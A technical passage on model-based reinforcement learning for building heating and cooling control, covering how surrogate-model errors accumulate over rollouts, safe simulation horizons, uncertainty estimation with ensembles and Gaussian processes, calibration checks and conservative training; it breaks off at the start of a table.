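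A network can predict the correct sign of a response and still get the temperature wrong. Jiang and colleagues trained a policy in their constrained network and ran it in the student office, where it reduced the heating and cooling load by about 31% in a three-month trial. By then the students had moved out and heat lamps had replaced them. The network's predictions still included the heat from the old occupants and were too high, so at first the policy cooled the office before the temperature had reached the upper comfort limit.

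## Choosing how far ahead to simulate

A surrogate that responds correctly to actions still makes small errors, which add up along a rollout. With the earlier drift of 0.02 °C per step, the simulated room is 0.15 °C too cool after two hours and 1.1 °C too cool after a day. Short rollouts give the policy less error to exploit, but they may end before the benefit of an action appears. If a controller cools a building at 7:00 to reduce electricity use at 15:00, the saving comes 32 steps after the cost, so an eight-step rollout includes only the cost.

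Two settings determine how far into the future training extends. The *rollout length* k is the number of steps the surrogate simulates before restarting from another state. The discount factor γ sets the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), which can be longer than the rollout because a Q network can estimate rewards after the last simulated step.

Suppose the early cooling costs €1 and saves €1.50 eight hours later. With γ = 0.99, the saving counts for €1.09, so precooling pays. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, or γ = 0.909, the saving counts for €0.07, and the policy will not precool however accurate the surrogate is.

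### Why the error grows with the square of the horizon

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much a policy's expected return in the surrogate can differ from its return on the plant. It measures errors in the next state by the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the plant reaches state A with probability 0.70 and otherwise state B, and the surrogate predicts 0.69 for A, the distance is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance for any state and action, and ε_R the largest error in any expected reward. With rewards between 0 and 1,

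|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

Here V is the policy's expected return from some starting state on the plant, and V̂ is its expected return from the same state in the surrogate.

The derivation starts from the fact that the return from a state equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state. In symbols, V = R + γPV, where R contains the expected rewards and P the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. Subtracting the same equation for the surrogate gives

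V − V̂ = (R − R̂) + γ(P − P̂)V̂ + γP(V − V̂)

The reward error, R − R̂, is at most ε_R. No return can exceed 1/(1−γ), so moving a share δ of the probability to the wrong states changes the expected return by at most δ/(1−γ). The last term is the original difference again, one step later. If Δ is the largest difference for any starting state, then

Δ ≤ ε_R + γδ/(1−γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma. The horizon enters twice because a wrong state can affect the rewards of the whole remaining horizon, and this can happen at any step in it. With correct rewards and δ = 0.01, the lemma allows an error of 0.9 at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible return is 10. At γ = 0.99 it allows an error of 99 out of 100.

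The second figure is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the derivation can count the same probability as going wrong more than once. They instead track how much the two distributions of states still overlap, which is at least (1−δ)ᵗ after t steps. With correct rewards, this gives

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ))

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the new limit is 49.7 instead of 99. It can't be lowered without extra assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct two models that differ by exactly this amount. When δ is much smaller than 1−γ, the new limit is almost the same as the old one, so the square law still holds for small errors.

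The best policy in the surrogate can fall short of the best policy for the plant by up to twice the limit. In this example, twice the limit is 99.5 out of 100, so an error of one percentage point in the probabilities leaves practically no guarantee at a horizon of 25 hours.

### The safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tighter lemma to calculate how long the horizon can be before ε-exploitation, a reversal larger than the tolerance ε in both models, becomes possible. For such a reversal, the errors in the two policies' returns must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one must exceed ε. If the lemma limits every error to ε, no such reversal exists. Setting the limit equal to ε and solving for the effective horizon gives the *safe horizon*:

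H(ε, δ) = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, or 2.75 hours at 15 minutes a step. A horizon of one day, or 96 steps, requires a δ of about 0.00011, roughly 90 times smaller. The paper also gives a simpler and slightly stricter rule, √(ε/δ), which gives 10 steps in the first case.

The tolerance ε is measured in units of the reward range for one step. If the cost of a step can vary by €2, ε = 1 allows reversals of up to €2 in the discounted return, which is strict for a whole day. Allowing reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible return would raise the permitted δ for a one-day horizon to about 0.0012.

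Changing to hourly steps does not relax the requirement. A day then has 24 steps, but each step covers four times the cost, so the same tolerance in euros corresponds to ε = 0.25. The formula gives a required δ of about 0.00046 per hour, again about 0.00011 per quarter of an hour.

The formula is hard to apply to a real plant. It uses the worst case over all states and actions, so one badly predicted state determines δ even if no sensible policy ever reaches it. In the paper's two small examples of reversed rankings, the formula's upper limits on the reversal were 8.79 and 8.52, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and a surrogate with correct rewards. Nobody knows a building's true δ, because calculating it would require the exact probability of every outcome of every action.

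Many energy surrogates have a further problem because they output a single number. Suppose a surrogate predicts 25.1 °C, while wind and opening doors make the real temperature vary slightly around that value. The surrogate puts all its probability on exactly 25.1 °C, but the real temperature has a continuous distribution, which gives any single value a probability of zero. The total variation distance between the two is therefore 1, its maximum, although the prediction is correct on average. The safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, or two steps for ε = 1.

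A network that predicts a distribution does only a little better. If the plant and the surrogate both vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05 °C, and their averages differ by 0.02 °C, the total variation distance is 0.16 and the safe horizon is 3.5 steps. The horizon is this short even though no occupant would notice an error of 0.02 °C, because total variation measures only how much the distributions overlap, not how many degrees separate them. The formula is useful mainly because it shows that, at a fixed tolerance, doubling the horizon requires an error about four times smaller.

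### Branching short rollouts from recorded states

A common way to limit accumulated error is to restart the surrogate often from measured conditions. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, popularised this approach with an algorithm called *model-based policy optimisation* (MBPO). With a year of building records, it would work as follows:

1. Fit the surrogate to the records. MBPO uses an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a mean and a variance for the next state and reward.
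2. Pick a recorded moment at random, such as 14:00 on 12 July, and start the surrogate from the state measured then.
3. Simulate k steps. At each step the current policy chooses the action, and a randomly picked network from the ensemble predicts the result.
4. Store the simulated steps, then repeat from other recorded moments.
5. Update the policy and its Q network on the stored steps, and start new rollouts with the updated policy.

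Short simulations that start from recorded states are called *branched rollouts*, because each one branches off from the recorded history. A year of 15-minute data has about 35,000 recorded states, so running eight steps from each gives about 280,000 simulated steps, none more than two hours from a measured state. The original algorithm also keeps running the policy in the real environment and refits the surrogate to the new data, a correction that isn't possible in a project that works only from old records.

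The Q network accounts for everything after the last simulated step. Along a rollout, its updates amount to estimating the return as

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ Q(sₖ, aₖ)

With γ = 0.99 and k = 8, the Q value at the end of the rollout is weighted by 0.99^8, or about 92%. Without this value, very short rollouts would produce a short-sighted policy, as *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows for the extreme case in which only the immediate reward counts.

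*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) notes that the records in this scheme both determine where the surrogate is accurate and supply the starting states. If the old controller never precooled the building, the surrogate has little information about precooling, and no rollout can start on an afternoon when the walls are already cool.

#### Starting the network's memory

A recurrent surrogate needs past readings to start, because the latest ones alone do not show how much heat the walls hold. For an LSTM that reads a window of 12 rows, the engineer copies in the 12 recorded rows up to the branching point. After each simulated step, the new prediction and action replace the oldest row.

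An LSTM that carries its memory cell through the whole rollout needs a warm-up before the branching point. It starts with an empty memory and processes the recorded readings and actions, while the engineer discards its predictions. At the branching point, the cell c and the output h summarise this recorded history. From then on, the network's inputs are its own predictions and the policy's actions.

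The warm-up should be long enough for the building's earlier condition to stop mattering. In a room with a time constant of 20 hours, 86% of an initial temperature difference remains after three hours, 30% after one day and 9% after two. The engineer can calculate the surrogate's memory for every recorded moment in one pass and save it, but must recalculate it after each refit because the new network may represent the same information differently.

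A policy with its own memory needs the same preparation. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) starts each rollout from a recorded history and feeds that history to both the recurrent policy and the recurrent Q network.

### How many steps to simulate

Janner and colleagues derive a limit on how much branched rollouts can overstate a policy's return. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the new policy's action probabilities and the old policy's, ε_m the surrogate's error under the new policy, and r_max the largest reward. Their limit simplifies to

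2 r_max · [ γᵏ ε_π/(1−γ)² + k ε_m/(1−γ) ]

The first part shrinks as k grows, because more of the simulated behaviour comes from the new policy. The second part grows with k as model errors accumulate. The sum is smallest at about k = ln(ε_π/ε_m)/(1−γ), which is 69 steps when γ = 0.99, the policy difference ε_π is 0.10 and the model error ε_m is 0.05. If the model error is as large as the policy difference, the best length is zero, which means not using the surrogate.

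The formula shows which factors matter, but its values are too large to help choose k. Even at 69 steps, it allows the return to be overstated by about 1,700 times the largest reward, although the return can't exceed 100 times that reward. So k has to be chosen by experiment.

In experiments on simulated robots, Janner and colleagues got the best results on Hopper, a one-legged robot, by lengthening the rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, even though the model was still fairly accurate at that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. On the four-legged Ant, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, the same learning algorithm without a model, did after 3 million.

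In *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion*, Palenicek, Lutter and Peters (2022) separated the effect of rollout length from that of model error. They used rollouts of 1 to 30 steps to improve the Q network's training targets in five simulated tasks, with either a learned model or the exact simulator. With the exact simulator, longer rollouts mostly sped up learning, although the gains levelled off after 5 to 10 steps. With the learned model, rollouts longer than 3 or 5 steps hurt learning in every task except balancing a pendulum, and at 30 steps the policy failed to learn one task. Model error was therefore the main obstacle to longer rollouts, but even without it, very long rollouts were not much better than moderate ones.

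#### Predicted and actual returns

Short rollouts can keep the exploitation gap small. Janner and colleagues found that a Hopper policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the real environment. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. They suggest that short rollouts give a policy fewer chances to exploit the model's errors, but regularly adding new data probably helped too.

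*Dream-MPC* reports a small gap for the two-jointed pendulum and attributes it to short-range prediction and constant replanning, but this is weaker evidence. The controller predicted 15 steps ahead with a recurrent model that updates its memory from each new measurement. This version averaged only 147 points out of a possible 1,000, with a standard deviation of 101, so the test is little guide to how a policy that earns high returns would behave. In a separate test with a different model, planning further ahead than the default three steps sometimes lowered performance, which the paper attributes to inaccuracy beyond the horizon used in training.

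#### When short rollouts cause overestimation

Cutting rollouts short can also cause overestimation, even when the surrogate is perfect. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the exact simulator in existing methods that train on short branched rollouts. The methods failed completely on most tasks, although removing the model errors should have improved performance.

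This happens because a rollout can reach some states only at its last step. Suppose the office was never above 26 °C in the recorded heatwaves, and each rollout has four steps. With the cooling off, the simulated room might reach 26.8 °C only at the fourth step. Training uses the Q network's estimate for that state to update the values of earlier states. But the rollout stops before the policy can try any action at 26.8 °C, so training never corrects the estimate. If it is too high, the policy learns to let the room heat up.

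Sims and colleagues found that Q values grew enormously during training while the simulated rewards stayed realistic. Reward errors could have explained this growth only if the rewards had been around 100 million, but they were below 10. Improving the surrogate alone would therefore not solve the problem, and an engineer who sees Q values rise far above any plausible return should check the rollout length as well as the surrogate.

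#### Evidence for longer rollouts

Longer rollouts reduce the dependence on the Q network. With γ = 0.99, the network's estimate at the end of a rollout has a weight of 90% after 10 steps but only 13% after 200. Ni and colleagues use this effect in their NEUBAY algorithm, which sets no fixed rollout length and stops a rollout only when the models in its ensemble disagree too much. On most tasks, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps.

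A stricter stopping rule shortened NEUBAY's rollouts and lowered its scores. The loosest rule allowed disagreement up to the highest value in the records, and the average score on 12 walking and running datasets was 80.1. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the average fell to 22.5 and the Q values were far too high. This contradicts the usual advice to keep rollouts short, but NEUBAY lacks the penalty for unfamiliar actions that also holds Q values down in other methods.

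Using an ensemble of 100 networks instead of the usual handful, and adding *layer normalisation* to each network, helped the surrogate stay accurate for so long. Layer normalisation rescales the values inside the network at every step, which limits how far one prediction can move the state. In one test without it, the predicted states began to diverge after about 10 steps.

These results may not carry over to a building with an ordinary controller. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately varied behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow behaviour. Records from a rule-based controller usually show narrow behaviour. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, which a project with only historical records can't do.

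For a building, a reasonable initial rollout length is the longest delay the policy has to learn, such as the eight hours between early cooling and the afternoon saving. The engineer can compare this with how long the surrogate's error stays within tolerance, measured on actions chosen independently of the conditions. With the drift of 0.02 °C per step and a tolerance of 0.5 °C, the longest usable rollout is about 30 steps, or seven and a half hours, which is slightly too short. The Q network then has to estimate the savings that come after the rollout ends. It can do so more reliably if the planned excitation includes some mornings of early cooling, so that rollouts can start from afternoons in a precooled building.

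## Estimating where the surrogate is unreliable

A surrogate may stay accurate for eight hours on an ordinary day but for less than an hour in a heatwave, so no single rollout length suits both. An engineer who could estimate how reliable each prediction is could adapt training accordingly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests planning more conservatively, shortening rollouts or collecting more data wherever a model is uncertain. These remedies work only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the surrogate is wrong.

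### Separating noise from lack of data

People open doors and switch on computers at unpredictable times, so even the best possible model could not predict a room's temperature exactly. This *aleatoric uncertainty*, or noise, remains even with more data. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data and would shrink as more is collected. Model exploitation depends mainly on epistemic uncertainty, since random noise averages out over many rollouts.

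An ensemble can estimate both. Suppose M networks each predict a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for the next change in temperature, and μ̄ is the average of the means. The total variance is then

σ² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first term is the average noise that the networks predict. The second measures their disagreement and serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use an equivalent formula. The table applies it to five networks in the office example, with invented numbers:

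| Setpoint on a hot afternoon | Five predicted changes (°C) | Noise (°C) | Disagreement (°C) | Total (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5 °C, common in the records | −0.20, −0.21, −0.19, −0.20, −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 27 °C, absent from the records | +0.05, +0.25, +0.40, −0.10, +0.15 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The last three columns are standard deviations. An engineer who looked only at the total might consider predictions for an hour of unpredictable occupancy and for an unfamiliar setpoint equally doubtful, although more data would reduce the uncertainty only for the setpoint.

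To learn the noise term, the networks need a suitable loss, usually ½[(y − μ)²/σ² + ln σ²] for one prediction, where y is the recorded value. A small σ increases the penalty for errors, while the logarithm keeps σ from growing without limit.

A small change to this loss can make the noise estimate far too small. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained a recurrent surrogate for a four-legged robot and took its low predicted noise as a sign that the environment was nearly deterministic. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found another explanation in the released code, which draws a random value from the predicted distribution and squares its error. The expected loss is then (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest at σ = 0 whatever the real noise. In a test on artificial data with known noise, this loss produced a σ 22 times too small, while the standard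 loss came within 2% on average.

### Ensembles of LSTMs

To build an ensemble, the engineer trains perhaps five LSTMs on the same records, with different random starting weights and different batches of examples. The networks learn to make similar predictions where data are plentiful but extrapolate differently where data are sparse. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) trains its ensemble this way but says that some correlation between members may be inevitable.

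Five LSTMs take five times as much computation to train and run as one. Each also has its own internal state, which the engineer has to warm up before every rollout. Li and colleagues reduced the computation by sharing one recurrent network among five small output networks. Singh found that 89% of each ensemble member's parameters were shared, so the members could disagree only about information the shared part had retained. In a test on four independent sequences, training five separate networks halved the ratio of actual error to disagreement after 100 steps. The separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters, which may explain part of the improvement.

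The ensemble's disagreement also depends on how the rollout is run. Li and colleagues' released code averages the five predictions after each step and feeds the average back to every member. The disagreement at step 100 then reflects only how the members differ about that one step, not the error accumulated over the previous 99. Singh instead let each member continue from its own predictions under the same actions. If the stated uncertainty were right and the errors normally distributed, 68% of errors would be within one standard deviation. Only 4.6% were with averaging, compared with 33% with separate rollouts. Separate rollouts are the better choice for day-long rollouts in a building, but their disagreement may still be far too small.

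An ensemble of Q networks can also provide an uncertainty estimate. *Dream-MPC* multiplies the average of several Q values by their standard deviation and subtracts a small multiple of the result from the planning objective. In an energy project whose rewards are negated costs, the average Q value is negative, so subtracting the product would favour uncertain actions. Using the average's absolute value avoids this.

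### Dropout and Bayesian networks

*Dropout* switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but *Monte Carlo dropout* leaves it on, runs the same input through the network several times and uses the variation in the outputs to estimate epistemic uncertainty. For an LSTM, *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) applies the random masks to the inputs of the intermediate layers. In a rollout, each pass should keep the same mask throughout. Otherwise the network changes at every 15-minute step, and some of the differences between passes cancel.

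Dropout requires training only one network, but each simulated step takes perhaps 10 or 20 passes through it. The estimate also depends heavily on the dropout rate. Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured uncertainty two steps ahead in a recurrent model of a walking robot. Dropout rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 gave uncertainties of 0.083, 0.179 and 0.385. They wanted to lengthen the training rollouts as uncertainty fell, but at the two lower rates the rollouts stayed at the minimum of four steps. They therefore preferred a five-member ensemble, which matched the accuracy of fixed 32-step training with 72% less rollout computation.

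*Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026), which deals with models of building energy systems, gives the same warning about the dropout rate. It adds that dropout may understate uncertainty far from the training data, where a policy is most likely to find errors to exploit.

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights w given the data D is proportional to p(D|w) · p(w), so weights that fit the data well become more likely. The spread of predictions across plausible weights is the epistemic uncertainty. Computing the distribution over weights exactly is impractical for an LSTM with many thousands of them. Dropout is one way to approximate it. Another is the *Laplace approximation*, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights and draws several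 sets of weights from it.

### Gaussian processes and density models

A *Gaussian process* predicts by comparing a new input with all the recorded ones. The engineer chooses a *kernel* k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and records with similar inputs then have the most influence on the prediction. The variance at a new input x is

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σₙ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

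where X contains the recorded inputs, K the similarities between them and σₙ² the noise variance. I is the identity matrix. The second term is the reduction in uncertainty that the records provide.

With a single noise-free record at a setpoint of 25 °C and the kernel exp(−d²/2) for a distance of d degrees, the Gaussian process's standard deviation is zero at 25 °C, 47% of its maximum at 25.5 °C and 99% at 27 °C. Unlike a neural network, a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel always gives high uncertainty far from its data. The recorded outcomes affect the variance only through the choice of kernel and noise level. If the kernel assigns high similarity to distant inputs, the estimated uncertainty will be too low.

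The method scales poorly with the number of records. A year of 15-minute data gives a K with about 1.2 billion entries, and the time for an exact solution grows with the cube of the number of records. A Gaussian process also keeps no internal state, so it would need the whole window of past readings as input. The 12-row window used earlier has 84 numbers, and it is hard to learn which differences between such windows matter. Neither approach is clearly more accurate. *Using Bayesian deep learning approaches for uncertainty-aware building energy surrogate models* (2020) compared a dropout network with an approximate Gaussian process, which needs less computation than an exact one, on seven energy quantities, from fan to heating consumption. The dropout network had the lower average percentage error for four and the Gaussian process for three.

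*Density models* measure only how common an input is in the records. An engineer can calculate the input's distance to the nearest record, or its *Mahalanobis distance* from the average record, which accounts for how the readings vary together. These calculations work with any surrogate and need no retraining. They must include the action as well as the state, because a setpoint can be rare in the records even when the room's state is common.

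However, predictions on unfamiliar inputs can still be accurate. Lu and colleagues tested how well ensemble uncertainty identifies the largest 5% of prediction errors in simulated robots. Uncertainty was higher for a large error than for an ordinary one 91% of the time. It was higher for the inputs furthest from the data than for other inputs about 83% of the time. Some distant inputs had low uncertainty, and some of those predictions were accurate. A density model would reject these useful predictions, but it can also catch distant inputs where the ensemble's members agree on a wrong prediction.

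#### Comparing the estimates on unfamiliar actions

In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared many of these estimates on four *latent* surrogates, which compress each observation into an internal state and predict how that state changes. They replaced the planned actions in simulated rollouts with random ones and measured how much each estimate changed. In four tasks with DreamerV3, a widely used recurrent surrogate, the dropout estimate rose by at most 7%, and the Laplace estimate fell by up to 16%. The results varied greatly between surrogates. In one walking task, the dropout estimate rose more than fourfold with one surrogate and fell by 95% with another.

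Wen and colleagues' own method treats the outputs of the prediction network as amounts of evidence. The uncertainty is W/(W + S), where S is the total evidence and W is a constant set to 2. An extra term in the loss lowers S where experience does not support it. Random actions raised the uncertainty in every reported case, by factors of 1.15 to 5.62, and estimating it takes no extra passes through the network. But the method needs a surrogate that predicts discrete categories, so it does not directly apply to an LSTM that predicts temperature and energy use. The tests also did not include a building.

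### The CLUE study

CLUE is a building controller that uses a Gaussian process to estimate when its surrogate is too unreliable to use. Its developers presented it in 2023 and published an extended version the next year. *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2024) tested it only in simulation, using an EnergyPlus model of a five-zone, 463 m² office.

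They first measured the errors of an ordinary ensemble of neural networks trained on 120,000 15-minute steps, about 3.4 years, recorded under the default rule-based controller. Its average error over the following month was only 0.29 °C, but errors consistently exceeded 1 °C when the zone was above 32 °C. The training records clustered around 17.5 °C at night and 21 °C by day, so they included few temperatures that high.

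Collecting more data from the same controller did not solve the problem. Ding and colleagues varied the training set from 10 to 1,200 days. Even with what they call nearly four years of data, 2.1% of predictions were off by more than 2 °C, a deviation that would usually suggest a faulty sensor in a real building. Depending on the size of the training set, 68 to 89% of these large errors directly followed another, so a controller would often receive several bad predictions in a row.

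#### The Gaussian process and the fallback

CLUE's Gaussian process predicts the next zone temperature from eight inputs: the zone temperature, four weather readings, the number of occupants, and the heating and cooling setpoints. It uses no past readings. Its kernel has 65 adjustable parameters, too many to fit well to a few days of data. Ding and colleagues therefore trained the kernel on a year of data from each of several reference buildings, then adjusted it to the target building.

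The operator chooses the largest acceptable prediction error, such as 0.5 °C. CLUE compares past errors with the stated standard deviations and looks for the threshold that best separates errors above this limit from smaller ones. Every 15 minutes it then does the following:

1. Generate 1,000 candidate action sequences, each covering the next five hours.
2. Discard every sequence whose first action has an uncertainty above the threshold.
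3. Score the remaining sequences by predicted reward minus a small multiple of the uncertainty at each later step.
4. Combine the sequences, giving the most weight to those with high scores, and carry out the first action of the result.
5. If no sequence is left after the second step, hand control to the default controller.

The threshold applies only to the first action because CLUE measures the temperature again and replans before the second. The default controller may waste energy, but it does not depend on the surrogate.

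#### Results and limits

Ding and colleagues tested CLUE in January and July with weather from Pittsburgh, Tucson and New York. On average it had 12.07% fewer comfort violations than existing surrogate-based methods, with similar energy use. Its performance levelled off after seven days of data from the target building. The controller based on the neural-network ensemble needed 50 days to beat the default controller and another 250 to reach its best performance.

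On one January day, the controller without the fallback turned the heating off too early in the late afternoon, apparently because the surrogate overestimated how long the zone would stay warm. The zone was then outside the comfort range for 135 minutes. With the fallback, the default controller took over for two steps during that period and prevented the violation. Over the whole day, the default controller was in control for 26 of 85 steps, or about 30%.

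The threshold lets the operator trade energy for comfort. In Pittsburgh, moving from the loosest of three settings to the strictest lowered the violation rate by about 14% and raised energy use by about 1%.

The seven-day figure depends on having a year of data from each reference building. Without that data, the same kind of Gaussian process had a prediction error more than six times as large. An owner with no data from similar buildings should therefore not expect a week to be enough.

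The uncertainty estimate also raised many false alarms. In July in Pittsburgh, it flagged 99.9% of the predictions with errors above 1 °C, but only 5.6% of all flagged predictions had such an error. False alarms do little harm to comfort, since the default controller takes over, but they reduce the chance to save energy. Ding and colleagues also set the threshold using the same seven days they had used to tune the kernel, and errors on those days may be a poor guide to errors in the next season.

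### How the estimates fail

#### Errors that all members share

An ensemble can detect only errors on which its members differ. Suppose each member's prediction equals the true value plus a shared bias b and an individual error eₘ. The disagreement between members measures the spread of the eₘ and is unaffected by b, however many members there are. If b is 0.5 °C and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 °C, the ensemble appears accurate to 0.05 °C but is wrong by about 0.5 °C.

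Records without a sunshine sensor can cause such a bias. In the earlier example, cooling lowered the temperature by 0.6 °C, but in the records it appeared to raise the temperature by 0.2 °C. Five LSTMs trained on those records would all learn the same wrong effect. The effect of the unrecorded sunshine would appear as noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C for hours with cooling on, and the estimate of epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero. A Gaussian process would have the same problem, because cooling on and cooling off are both common in the records. This error can be found by testing how the surrogate responds to changed actions, but not from an uncertainty estimate.

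Singh's results show that the error can be larger than the disagreement implies, even for a single step from a measured state. For five separately trained networks, the mean squared error was 2.6 times what their disagreement implied. The ratio was 7.6 for Singh's own networks, which share a part, and 174 for Li and colleagues' released model. The first two ratios are rough because they come from only four independent test sequences.

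#### Rollouts that return to familiar states

In some recurrent surrogates, the estimated uncertainty falls while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied latent surrogates in four simulated movement tasks. They started 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states, where an ensemble of five networks disagreed strongly. The disagreement soon fell to its normal level, but the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The surrogate's internal state had apparently drifted back to a region with plenty of training data, while the real system would have gone elsewhere. These familiar regions also seemed to coincide with successful behaviour, and the predicted rewards were systematically too high.

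Something similar could happen in an energy surrogate. Suppose a rollout starts in a room at 31 °C after a cooling failure, and within an hour the LSTM's memory returns to the pattern of an ordinary afternoon at 24 °C. All ensemble members might then predict a comfortable temperature while the real room is still hot. Berger and colleagues suspect that the way their models compress images causes this, so an LSTM trained directly on measured temperatures may be less affected. An engineer can check for this by starting rollouts from the most extreme recorded states and comparing how fast the surrogate and the real room return to normal.

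#### Policies that find the remaining errors

A policy trained without regard to the surrogate's uncertainty tends to move into states where that uncertainty is high, as Zymla and colleagues observed. A policy trained to avoid those states can still exploit errors that the uncertainty estimate misses.

Suppose the surrogate badly underestimates energy use for one setting in a hundred, and the uncertainty estimate flags nine in ten of these bad settings. One setting in a thousand is then bad but unflagged. A search through 50 random settings has a 5% chance of including one of these, whereas without the estimate it would have a 40% chance of including an unflagged bad setting. With 1,000 settings, the chance is 63% even with the estimate. Thousands of policy updates are effectively a very large search, so even a small share of missed errors can determine the result.

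Lu and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates on policies that exploit the surrogate. They trained policies with no penalty for uncertainty and selected the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their true returns. They then replayed the states and actions from the surrogate rollouts in the true simulator to measure the error of each prediction. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between ensemble uncertainty and error was 0.82 on data from other policies but 0.61 on the exploiting policies' rollouts. For Hopper, another simulated robot, it was 0.79 on both. An uncertainty estimate that works well on recorded data may therefore be less reliable for a trained policy, though how much less depends on the system.

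### Checking stated uncertainty against actual error

A *calibration* check tests whether the surrogate's predicted uncertainties match its actual errors. The engineer groups predictions on held-out data by their predicted standard deviation, then plots the typical error in each group against that standard deviation. If the surrogate is well calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. The predicted standard deviation has to include the noise term because the measured errors also include noise.

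The check should use actions chosen independently of the conditions, such as planned excitation, and then actions that the policy prefers. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Stated standard deviation (°C) | Typical error, planned excitation (°C) | Typical error, policy's preferred actions (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The surrogate appears nearly calibrated on the excitation data. But among predictions with a stated uncertainty of 0.10 °C, the policy tends to choose actions for which the error is more than three times that uncertainty. The engineer should also plot the signed errors, as in the earlier response tests.

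Lu and colleagues could replay a policy's actions from any state because their system was a simulator. Nobody can reset a real building to a chosen state, so the engineer has to search the excitation data for moments when the logged action was close to the policy's choice. If there are too few, the operator can try some of the policy's preferred actions for a few hours, within safe limits and under supervision. A physics simulator of a similar building can provide more cases, but it may not share the real building's peculiarities.

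#### Repeating the check along a rollout

The engineer also has to test predictions at several horizons, such as one step, two hours and a full day. In Singh's test of Li and colleagues' model, the predicted standard deviation had to be multiplied by 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368 steps for 68% of errors to fall within it, so no single correction factor could work at all three horizons.

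Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each distance on nine recorded episodes and tested the factors on the tenth. This corrected the share of errors within one standard deviation. But at 100 steps, only 84% were within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. For models tested on episodes outside their training data, the correction worked in only 72 of 180 cases.

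*Conformal calibration* sets such a factor without assuming a normal distribution. The engineer divides the size of each held-out error by its stated standard deviation and finds the value below which, for example, 90% of these ratios fall. If that value is 3.2, the 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus 3.2 standard deviations. *UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal calibration because the scale of ensemble disagreement differs from task to task. The 90% coverage is guaranteed only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. A new policy breaks that condition by choosing different actions, so the engineer has to repeat the check after training.

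The number of independent tests is much smaller than the number of predictions. The 96 steps of a day-long rollout share the same weather and starting state, so they count as roughly one test. Singh counted only non-overlapping sequences as separate evidence, and with four such sequences, no comparison could be statistically significant. Two weeks of excitation data provide about 14 day-long tests, too few to measure rare large errors.

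An error estimate on the wrong scale can still be useful if it ranks the errors correctly. In Singh's test, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over 100 steps, even though disagreement greatly underestimated the error. An engineer could use such an estimate to discard the tenth of simulated steps with the highest estimated error, but not to put a margin of error on a predicted saving.

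## Penalising and excluding doubtful simulated experience

With an uncertainty estimate, training can subtract a penalty from the reward where the networks' predictions disagree, or end the rollout there. Without one, it can lower the estimated value of actions that are more common in the simulation than in the records. These methods are all called *conservative* because they assume a worse outcome where the surrogate is uncertain.

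*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy trained only on stored records needs this caution because it can't test uncertain actions and correct its estimates. A policy that learns on the plant benefits from optimism about such actions, because trying them produces data that correct the estimates.

Suppose five networks predict a building's electricity use for one day under a familiar action and an unfamiliar one:

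| Action | Five predictions (kWh) | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean plus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
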